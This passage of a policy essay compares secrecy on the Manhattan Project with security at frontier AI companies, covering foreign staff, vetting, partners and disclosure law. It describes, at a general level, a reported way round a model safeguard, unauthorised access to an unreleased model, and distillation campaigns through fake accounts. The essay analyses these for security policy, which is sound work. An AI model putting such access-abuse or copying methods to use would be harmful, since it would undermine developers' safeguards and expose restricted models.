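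Anthropic knew who its own employees were, but it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone the same day. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any trick. It later reported that in its own tests every model, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit. The government has not published its evidence.

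Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions under which Lutnick claimed authority. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

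The second provision was an awkward basis for an order covering Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country. More broadly, it was unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The bureau had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the technology or source code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

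Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting a foreign person query Fable is not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and a user sees only Fable's answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce might reply that distillation lets customers copy a model's abilities from its answers. But people can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from a compiled program, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person a compiled program as a deemed export.

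This argument helps customers more than staff. An employee who handles the weights directly has the technology itself, and the essay accepts that such access is probably a release. An order restricting foreign employees' access to weights would therefore be much easier to defend than the one Lutnick wrote. But many employees use models through much the same interface as customers, and the argument against the order still applies to them.

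Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. Three days after it arrived, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called its legal authority "plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), though he found the facts unclear. He has suggested that individual answers from a model might count as controlled technology, which would avoid the question of whether access is a release. But the letter targeted the models, not particular answers. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, read the published text and thought it was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

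Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said in an interview that he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

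On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes as removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5. Read literally, the letter let a foreign engineer at Anthropic use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was built for the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

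Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its case. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful, so Commerce could try the same approach again.

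Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the first letter and had not needed to. Applications for export licences normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself, and warned that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" for companies that did not cooperate voluntarily with the administration's new testing scheme (S&P Global, 2026).

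The order restricted staff broadly but named only two models. It barred an employee from Toronto from using a product the company had just launched, without any inquiry into that employee's conduct. The America First Policy Institute points out that foreign employees could still use a more capable model that Anthropic had not yet announced, and it cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without any controls. A rule meant to stop insiders from misusing dangerous models would have to cover unreleased models first.

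### Excluding foreign staff

Some administration officials had raised the idea of going further and barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, according to a report in *The Information* that Just Security cites. Industry opposition kept the idea out of an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June.

The best argument for exclusion is that companies are bad at finding the few people who would betray them. A Chinese citizen may be loyal to an employer and still have parents whom the Chinese state can threaten, and Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. An employer usually can't tell whether such pressure exists. A ban would require no intelligence files and would take effect at once. In a paper, the America First Policy Institute adds that employees typically have unrestricted access to unreleased models, and that one of them could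 use such a model to attack American infrastructure for the Chinese government. The paper's proposed remedies concern testing, access and reporting to the government, and don't include a ban.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, however. The atomic spies Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and George Koval came from New York or Iowa. A ban that used the export-law definition of a foreign person would not cover permanent residents, so it would have missed Ding. Extending it to permanent residents would exclude many more senior researchers, because many come to the United States as students and stay.

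People whom one country turns away can also work for another. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged Communist ties. The American government kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. Kraus argues similarly that talented researchers will exist regardless of American policy, and that the United States gains when they work there. He notes that six of the eight people who wrote the 2017 transformer paper were born outside the United States.

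Kraus is less convincing when he says that only a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal secrets and that China, already close behind, has little to gain from copying. One person can be enough to give away a method, and a country close behind can use it sooner than one far behind. He does better with his practical suggestion that companies could tighten their security and vet employees, perhaps with government help.

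The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, wants the Defense Department to identify and recruit the best foreign AI researchers, including people at Chinese laboratories. Its *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) calls the idea Project Paperclip 2.0, after the programme that brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The paper also asks for clear guidance on deemed exports, because many foreign inventors avoid starting defence-related companies while the rules are unclear.

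### Vetting by access

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have long employed foreign nationals around controlled technology under technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks in these plans for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Most employees get everything they need for their work, and the company applies for licences or sets up barriers for the others.

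Just Security proposes that AI companies adopt such plans and match the depth of vetting to the harm each employee could do. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether their names appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether those models help with weapons or hacking, would answer questions about regular travel, business interests and continuing contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would keep checking them after hiring. The company could borrow the government's guidelines for security clearances, which cover foreign influence and money troubles.

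The questions about contacts come from the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on weapons. Those rules let some companies share weapons data with employees of other nationalities if they screen those employees for contacts that suggest a risk. The advantage is that a Canadian with a business partner in Beijing gets more scrutiny than a Chinese researcher with no such ties. Discrimination law still applies, so a company would be safest asking everyone in the same job the same questions.

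AI companies would have to adapt these plans because a model can produce sensitive information that nobody has stored. Companies in other industries log who opens which files. Just Security recommends that AI companies instead record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. These records would deter misuse and help the company report violations. They would also contain much of a company's current research, so an intruder who reached them could learn a great deal about its methods.

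Some employees would still need licences. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the technology will go elsewhere. The company must keep the employee off the controlled work until the government decides. Companies can release some technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The State Department's policy is to refuse them licences for weapons data. Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep Chinese employees away from tests designed to draw out weapons information, but could let them use the models for other work.

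That is a much smaller exclusion than the June order imposed, and the law gives employers a defensible reason for it. Its weakness is the vetting, because a determined spy will lie on a questionnaire about foreign contacts. The Army had agents to check the answers, but a company would need the government to do that. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers AI companies help with vetting if they choose to ask for it.

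## Commercial partners, investors and regulators

An AI company also has to trust people it doesn't employ and can't vet. Cloud companies hold its models, contractors help train them, investors read its accounts, and customers use its products. The Manhattan Project depended on outsiders almost as much, since private firms built and ran its plants. But the Army funded the work and was its only customer, and hardly anyone outside the government could demand to know what the Army was buying.

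### A single buyer

Gosling compares the Manhattan District to a large construction company that bought land, awarded contracts and ordered materials. The District's main contracts generally paid a firm's costs plus a fixed fee. DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. A firm on these terms did not lose money by hiring more guards or waiting for clearances. By contrast, a supplier working for an AI company at a fixed price pays for security out of its own profit.

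Despite compartmentalisation, DuPont's senior executives had to know what the plant was for so that they could judge whether the company could build it. Others at the firm learned much less. By Groves's later account, the company's president told the directors they could read the papers lying face down in front of them, but they voted on the contract without turning any over.

The project could also obtain scarce equipment without explaining why it needed it. The War Production Board, which controlled industrial output, ranked programmes by urgency, and manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them by rating. According to The Manhattan District, the project began in July 1942 with the AA-3 rating given to other war construction, because a higher one would have attracted attention. Early in 1943, when the project was negotiating a $5 million order with General Electric, about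 80 percent of the company's orders already had a better rating.

Groves had foreseen the difficulty. From September 1942 his officers could give individual orders the top rating, AAA. The Board normally required a detailed justification for each use, but it let the project's liaison officer in Washington issue these ratings himself and report them within a day. From October 1944 to February 1945 the project's AAA orders came to about $9 million, 41 percent of the national total. An official who added up the orders could have seen how important the project was, but not what it was making.

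In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the Manhattan Project under the heading "expediting production", as the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One senator learned of the secret briefing on the project by telephone an hour beforehand, and the caller told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, described growing impatience in Congress in early 1945 with the Manhattan Project, which employed 120,000 people and had already spent $1.2 billion. Robert Patterson was the Under Secretary of War, and his department had refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending visit Hanford. At a meeting with Albert Engel, a congressman who was threatening to expose the project, Patterson said that he did not know its nature himself. He recommended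 showing Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing and roads, which might answer rumours of waste without revealing what the plants made.

Investors and customers, rather than Congress, fund a private AI company, and they want to see what they are paying for.

### What each partner can see

Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google own many of the data centers where AI companies train and run their models. The weights are on the host's machines, so a dishonest administrator, or an intruder who controls the server management software, might be able to copy them. Encryption reduces this risk if the weights are readable only inside the chip using them, but not every system does this. The host can also see how many chips a customer is using and when, which gives some indication of the size of a training run.

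Chip makers learn a company's plans from its orders, often long before the chips arrive. Their engineers also help customers run models efficiently, and may learn how a model's work is divided among thousands of chips. A firm that designs a chip jointly with an AI company, as Broadcom does with OpenAI, knows even more, because the design reflects the models the chip is meant to run. Toner told senators in April 2026 that stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to Taiwan's TSMC. The District hid its needs by spreading orders over several suppliers, but an AI company has few suppliers available.

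Corporate customers can reveal early product plans or pass on records of their conversations with the model, and they are hard to monitor because there are so many of them. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, told a congressional commission that AI companies often depend on "providing access to their technology at extreme scales" (Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

Investors see forecasts, computing budgets and sometimes unreleased products. They would have little reason to steal weights, but a rival could learn a lot from how much a company plans to spend on its next model. Many investors also back more than one AI company. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI told investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose it if they made more than passive investments in competitors. This condition works only while investors want the information more than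 the other investment.

One partner can fill several of these roles. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells its models to other businesses and builds competing models. Findings by Amazon's researchers about Claude Fable 5 reached the government before the June 2026 letter. Anthropic could not have ordered those researchers to keep quiet the way Groves could order a contractor to.

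### Mercor

Contractors who prepare training data can reveal what a company is trying to teach its models, because their instructions and grading rules show which skills the company wants to improve and what it counts as a good answer. Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, pays doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce such data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

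In late March 2026 an attacker published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The altered versions stole passwords and access keys from systems that installed them, including Mercor's. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

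In its statement of 25 June, Mercor (2026) said the effect on customers' information was "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Toner had told senators in April that hackers took four terabytes of data, much of which could probably be used to train advanced models. Toner was relying on early reports and Mercor had since finished its investigation, but Mercor also had a lawsuit and its reputation to consider. It said all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months, so it seems to have lost little business over the breach.

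Some useful information probably escaped. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 40 companies so that they could find flaws in their own systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

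The group reportedly used the model without copying its weights or attacking anyone with it. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also said China must already have got in. That was a guess, but a spy could have taken the same route.

An attacker compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. In *LiteLLM release v1.107.0 Compromised*, Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026) reported that one new version contained software that stole credentials, and that they had withdrawn it. Groves's inspectors could visit any firm that held a project contract, but many users of a free tool have no contract with its makers, so they can't require an inspection.

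### Selling answers to a competitor

A rival can copy skills from a model by buying access to it, without breaking in. In distillation, a developer writes questions that exercise a particular skill, such as fixing software, sends them to a stronger model and trains its own model on the good answers. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the weaker model can learn those too. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Google does with its Flash series.

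In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account over weeks or months, which a busy legitimate customer could easily match. Anthropic found the accounts through shared network addresses and other patterns that linked them, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

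Distillation attacks continued after developers detected earlier ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) reported that Anthropic later told senators Alibaba had used the accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Blocking suspicious accounts doesn't stop those sales. China rejects the accusations.

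Distillation breaks the companies' terms of service, but Lohn said it was uncertain whether American laws on computer crime, copyright or economic espionage cover it. He thought a Senate bill introduced that April, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, might be weaker than its title suggests. The companies also attract limited sympathy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people accuse them of training on others' work without permission.

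Companies can make their models harder to copy, but doing so hurts some honest users. In a September 2026 joint advisory, the National Security Agency and two other federal agencies recommended that companies look for accounts whose use is unusually heavy for what they pay, and subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers. Toner had warned that strict measures would wrongly flag ordinary customers. Those customers would then be paying for deliberately worse answers.

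Withholding a model prevents its distillation but gives a foreign government more reason to steal it. Lohn noted that China could not try Mythos, so it would have to steal it to learn what the model could do.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Toner testified that distillation gives Chinese developers some benefit but is unlikely to be the sole "or even primary" reason they keep up with American companies. A developer can use it only to speed up or skip part of training. She thought other factors, including China's own research and other forms of theft, mattered at least as much.

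In their September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI took a much stronger position. They called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, named six companies, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of data gained by distillation.

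The agencies inferred the importance of distillation largely from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, but a large campaign can contribute little. They counted billions of tokens taken, whereas developers train frontier models on trillions of words. That difference doesn't show that distillation was unimportant, though, because a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training.

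The agencies listed twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released both of its own models. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then much of the list is irrelevant to how DeepSeek produced the model that surprised the industry in January 2025. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers in 2025 that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

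The agencies may have secret evidence that Toner lacked, but her estimate is the safer one on the public evidence. Even Anthropic could not say precisely how much the companies had gained, though its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Fox News that the improvement was "substantial".

### What the law makes a company tell

Groves's inspectors checked contractors' stock filings for secrets. An AI company has no such help, and it must satisfy several regulators whose purpose is to make companies disclose information.

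A company that sells shares to the public must publish a document describing its business, finances and main risks, with its important contracts attached. It doesn't have to explain how it trains its models. It can black out contract terms that are confidential and not material to investors, but it can't leave out a serious risk just because disclosing it would help a competitor. Once listed, it must report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. It may omit technical details that would hamper its response, and the Attorney General can delay the report if publication would endanger national security or public safety. Another rule keeps classified information out of these filings, but it covers only information that an official has classified.

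Private companies avoid most of this disclosure, but a partner's filing can still reveal their plans. When the cloud company CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in March 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to pay it up to $11.9 billion for computing.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. The law also protects some whistleblowers. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five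 years. Patterson's breakdown for Engel also left things out, but Engel had no right to an explanation of what was missing.

California's SB 53 has few requirements concerning theft. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company might therefore have nothing to report under this part of the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the California law closely and also allows redactions for trade secrets, but shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours. Lohn described the two laws' requirements as "generic demands for incident reporting and abstract cyber defenses".

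The European Union can ask for much more. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models there to document each model's design, size, training methods, data and computing use. The public sees only a summary of the training data, but the EU's AI Office can request the technical documentation. Companies that offer the most capable models must also assess risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. When it investigates, the European Commission can seek access to the model itself, including its source code.

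European officials must keep trade secrets confidential, request only what they need and protect what they receive. But a company can't refuse a proper request merely because the answer is a trade secret. So a description of a training method that a company has kept from most of its engineers could end up in a government office in Brussels, and its secrecy would then depend on that office's security. Toner suggests a safer arrangement for sensitive material, in which an independent auditor inspects it at the company's site under a confidentiality agreement.

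### Partners with better defences

Partners can also make a company more secure. Revenue from customers pays for the security staff that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring, and the largest cloud companies have been defending themselves against foreign intelligence services since long before either was founded. A young company that built its own data centres to avoid depending on Amazon or Google would probably protect its weights less well. Sharing a model with outsiders can also improve security outside the company. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

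A strong reputation does not guarantee good security. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. In 2024 a federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate.

The case for relying on partners is stronger for model weights, which one well-defended host can hold, than for training methods and data, which may pass through many small suppliers. The Army could put its own security officers into a small supplier, while an AI company has to write its requirements into the contract and be ready to switch suppliers. The most useful requirement may be that contractors work on the customer's own systems, which Mercor credited with limiting its customers' losses.

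## Patriotic consent

The Army could inspect a contractor's files and threaten its staff with prison, but it could not watch some 600,000 people at once. Most of them kept quiet anyway. The project's official history, in a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, attributes this largely to "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the reasoning that less publicity would leave the enemy knowing less and preserve the surprise. An AI company has staff from many countries and no declared war, so it needs to give them other reasons to keep quiet.

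### What the workers said

Esther Stenstrom drew machine parts at Y-12, the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Her brother was a pilot serving in Germany, and her husband had volunteered for military service, but officials asked him to work at Oak Ridge instead. In the Nuclear Museum's *Esther Stenstrom’s Interview*, recorded in 2013, she said she had no idea what the parts were for, and that this didn't bother her "because it was war and we wanted to get the war over".

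Gladys Evans grew up in Sweetwater, Tennessee, about fifty miles from Oak Ridge. As a schoolgirl she worked in a hardware store whose owner filled the window with photographs of local men who had gone to war. She kept the photographs straight and, when a man died, returned his to the family. In the Nuclear Museum's *Gladys Evans’ Interview*, she said this made her want to help. She took a job at Oak Ridge in 1944 and ended up adjusting the dials on a machine that separated uranium, and tried to run it as hard as it would go.

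Others accepted the work knowing even less. The recruiter who interviewed Bill Wilcox, a young chemist, wouldn't tell him where he would work or what kind of chemistry he would do, only that it was "war work", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Life at Oak Ridge*.

These people agreed to keep silent, but not to build an atomic bomb, because nobody had told them about it. Stenstrom learned what Oak Ridge had been making after news of Hiroshima reached Knoxville, where she was shopping for her baby. She was thankful to have worked there. Evans found the news eerie and said she hadn't known what an atomic bomb was. Keeping silent was also easy for them, because someone who knows only that a needle should stay below a certain mark has little to give away.

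The Army encouraged this attitude but did not rely on it alone. It made every worker sign a pledge and ran what the Nuclear Museum calls a "massive 'propaganda' campaign" against loose talk. Evans remembered posters of the three wise monkeys that threatened a $10,000 fine and jail. She also remembered being frightened because she never knew who might be a security informant, and decades later she learned that her husband had been one.

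The interviews are imperfect evidence because people gave them sixty or seventy years later, knowing the war had been won, and those who hated the place were probably less likely to agree to one. But the motives the interviewees describe match those in the Army's own history, compiled in the 1940s.

### What the scientists knew

The scientists did know the purpose, and many had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In a July 1945 petition, Leo Szilard recalled this fear and wrote that Germany's defeat had removed it. Yet almost everyone stayed at work after Germany surrendered in May. Joseph Rotblat, who had left some months earlier, was nearly alone in doing so. Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, said long afterwards that leaving had not occurred to him. By May 1945 the project had momentum, and Americans were still dying in the war with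 Japan.

People also expected the secrecy to ease when the war ended. Within a week of Hiroshima, the government published an account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay based on historians' work and Soviet intelligence records, explains that officials hoped to make clear what people could now discuss. Otherwise, they expected a stream of disclosures from journalists and tens of thousands of former employees. Groves evidently doubted that patriotism would keep his workers silent once the war was over. He was right about the scientists, who were publicly lobbying Congress over atomic policy by that autumn.

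An AI researcher cannot look forward to a date when secrecy will end, because by the time one method is obsolete, the company will have newer ones to protect.

### Counting the leaks

Besides about 1,500 leak cases, the official history lists more than 1,200 cases of mishandled classified material that led to corrective action, over 1,000 investigations of suspected subversion, about 100 of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. The project hired roughly 610,000 people, so there was about one leak case for every 400 hires. The true rate of careless talk must have been higher, since agents could investigate only what they heard about, though some of the cases did not involve employees.

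In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached sermons contrasting the devastating energy in a little uranium-235 with the infinitely greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. An employee responsible for a disclosure usually received a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again, which was enough for people who had been careless but were on the Army's side.

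Patriotic consent gave the Army too much confidence. The Manhattan District history states that agents had detected the espionage attempts, and that prompt action was felt to have stopped "any substantial amount of Project information" from getting out. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) dates the passage to 1944, though it may be slightly later, because Groves commissioned the history only towards the end of that year. Either way, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were all at Los Alamos by then, and the Army suspected none of them.

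The Army had given the three men their access, and none knew about the other two. All had volunteered or agreed to spy without needing the money.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the most. He began with British research in 1941 and later passed on American methods of separating uranium isotopes and a detailed design of the plutonium bomb. He had been a Communist activist in Germany and fled to Britain after Hitler took power. In his confession he said he had learned to put the Communist Party's judgement above his own ideas of decency and had kept his friendships and his spying in separate parts of his mind. Time's *East Germany Return of the Traitor* puts his total payment at $280.

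Among the wartime secrecy powers, vetting failed in Fuchs's case. A German consul told the Bristol police in 1934 that Fuchs was a Communist, but British officials gave the accusation little weight because it came from the Nazis. Groves accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs, although American investigators could have insisted on seeing the British file.

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by decrypting Soviet cables after the war. William Skardon, an interrogator from MI5, Britain's security service, confronted him in December 1949. Fuchs denied everything, then confessed a month later, saying his conscience had compelled him, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In his signed statement, reproduced in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had last handed over information in February or March 1949. He also wrote of a "deep rooted firmness" in the English people he had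 met at Harwell, the British atomic laboratory.

Fuchs's confession may not show that decent colleagues had changed his mind, because Skardon had let him think he might keep his job if he confessed. After his release from prison, Fuchs told Soviet intelligence officers the opposite at a Moscow restaurant, saying that bourgeois ideas had led him astray and he had since corrected himself.

### Theodore Hall

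Hall was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York. He described the implosion method, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates, and passed on information about separating uranium. Soviet scientists could compare his account of the bomb with Fuchs's, and the match reassured them that neither was an American trick.

In notes from Soviet intelligence files, he is recorded as saying at the time that the Soviet Union was the only country that "could be trusted with such a terrible thing", and that since other countries would have the bomb anyway, it should be able to follow their progress and avoid blackmail at a peace conference. In the 1990s he said he had feared an American monopoly and had meant only to tell the Soviets that the project existed. According to the essay on nuclear espionage, his earlier talk of following experiments and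 construction contradicts this later account.

Secrecy powers gave the government several chances to catch Hall. He had been active in left-wing causes at college, but his vetting did not stop the laboratory from hiring him at 18. The mail censors apparently overlooked the left-wing publications he received at Los Alamos. When the Army withdrew his clearance in June 1946, it still did not know he was a spy. It acted partly because of those publications and partly because his sister-in-law in England had jokingly asked in a letter for something that went off with a big bang for Guy Fawkes Day.

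### David Greenglass

Greenglass, an Army machinist, supplied sketches of implosion parts and a piece of the triggering mechanism. His information was cruder than that of the two physicists, partly because compartmentalisation meant he saw only the components he worked on. His wife Ruth carried information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who was already a Soviet agent. Greenglass later said, "I was young, stupid, and immature, but I was a good Communist."

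Being drafted and under military command did not stop David Greenglass from spying, nor did the threat of a court martial or the death penalty for wartime espionage. The FBI found him in 1950 only because Klaus Fuchs's confession had led it to the courier both men used.

### From whom the secret held

The US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995) concludes that the project kept its secret from Germany and Japan, which heard only rumours. The German physicists the British were holding at a country house near Cambridge at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Most Americans, and most of Congress, were just as surprised.

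Luck also helped keep the Manhattan Project secret. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that an enemy agent could have made use of the *Cleveland Press* story about Los Alamos, which even reported rumours of huge explosions there, but the Axis powers don't seem to have followed it up.

Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Besides the three spies at Los Alamos, the British physicist Alan Nunn May passed on what he learned in Canada and on visits to the Chicago laboratory, where he once met Groves. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet intelligence never identified him. Several other sources are known only by code names.

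OSTI thinks espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, while David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, suggests two or three years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. A rival AI company that hired two researchers from the same laboratory could gain similar certainty by comparing what they told it.

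OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have prevented Soviet penetration, given how many educated Americans and Britons sympathised with communism. This may be too forgiving. The FBI and Army intelligence were hostile to each other, and Groves told Congress after the war that his security system had concentrated on indiscretions rather than disloyalty. But more vigilance would not have solved the underlying problem, because some of the motives that kept people from helping Germany did not apply to the Soviet Union. It was an American ally, and its army was doing much of the fighting against Hitler. Hall and Fuchs could want Germany beaten as much as anyone at Los Alamos and still pass information about the bomb to the Soviets.

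### Protest inside the project

Other scientists had worries similar to Hall's but followed the rules. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the laboratory, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. They rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr's activities investigated to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

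At Chicago, James Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists, including Szilard. Its report of 11 June 1945 warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and cost the United States the world's trust. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials when the time came, and he took the report to Washington himself. Stimson was unavailable, so Franck left it with an aide. A few days later Oppenheimer and three other scientific advisers told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

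Szilard's petition of 17 July asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed it. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman did not see it before the bombings. When Szilard wanted to publish it afterwards, the Army told him it was secret.

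A poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July suggests that the signatories' views were not unusual. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way the military thought most effective. The largest group, 46 percent, favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though "military demonstration" was ambiguous and might have meant an attack on a town. Still, many people who disagreed with the government about the bomb's use told no outsider that it existed. They could keep the secret without approving of the project's leaders because they wanted the same side to win.

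### Staff who disagree about military work

Employees of AI companies are not united by a war, and the estimates given earlier suggest that a large share of them are foreign nationals. Foreign birth did not prevent loyalty on the Manhattan Project, and some Chinese researchers in California may distrust the Chinese government as Hans Bethe distrusted the Nazis. Others may have no quarrel with their home country, and neither law nor public consensus requires them to treat it as an enemy.

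American employees are divided too. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. It then promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

Opposition depends heavily on the kind of military work. In a survey of 524 machine learning researchers published in 2021 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 58 percent strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for military surveillance and 6 percent for logistics. In a smaller CSET survey in 2020, more American AI professionals were positive than negative about Pentagon-funded projects. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and the people now building frontier models may think differently.

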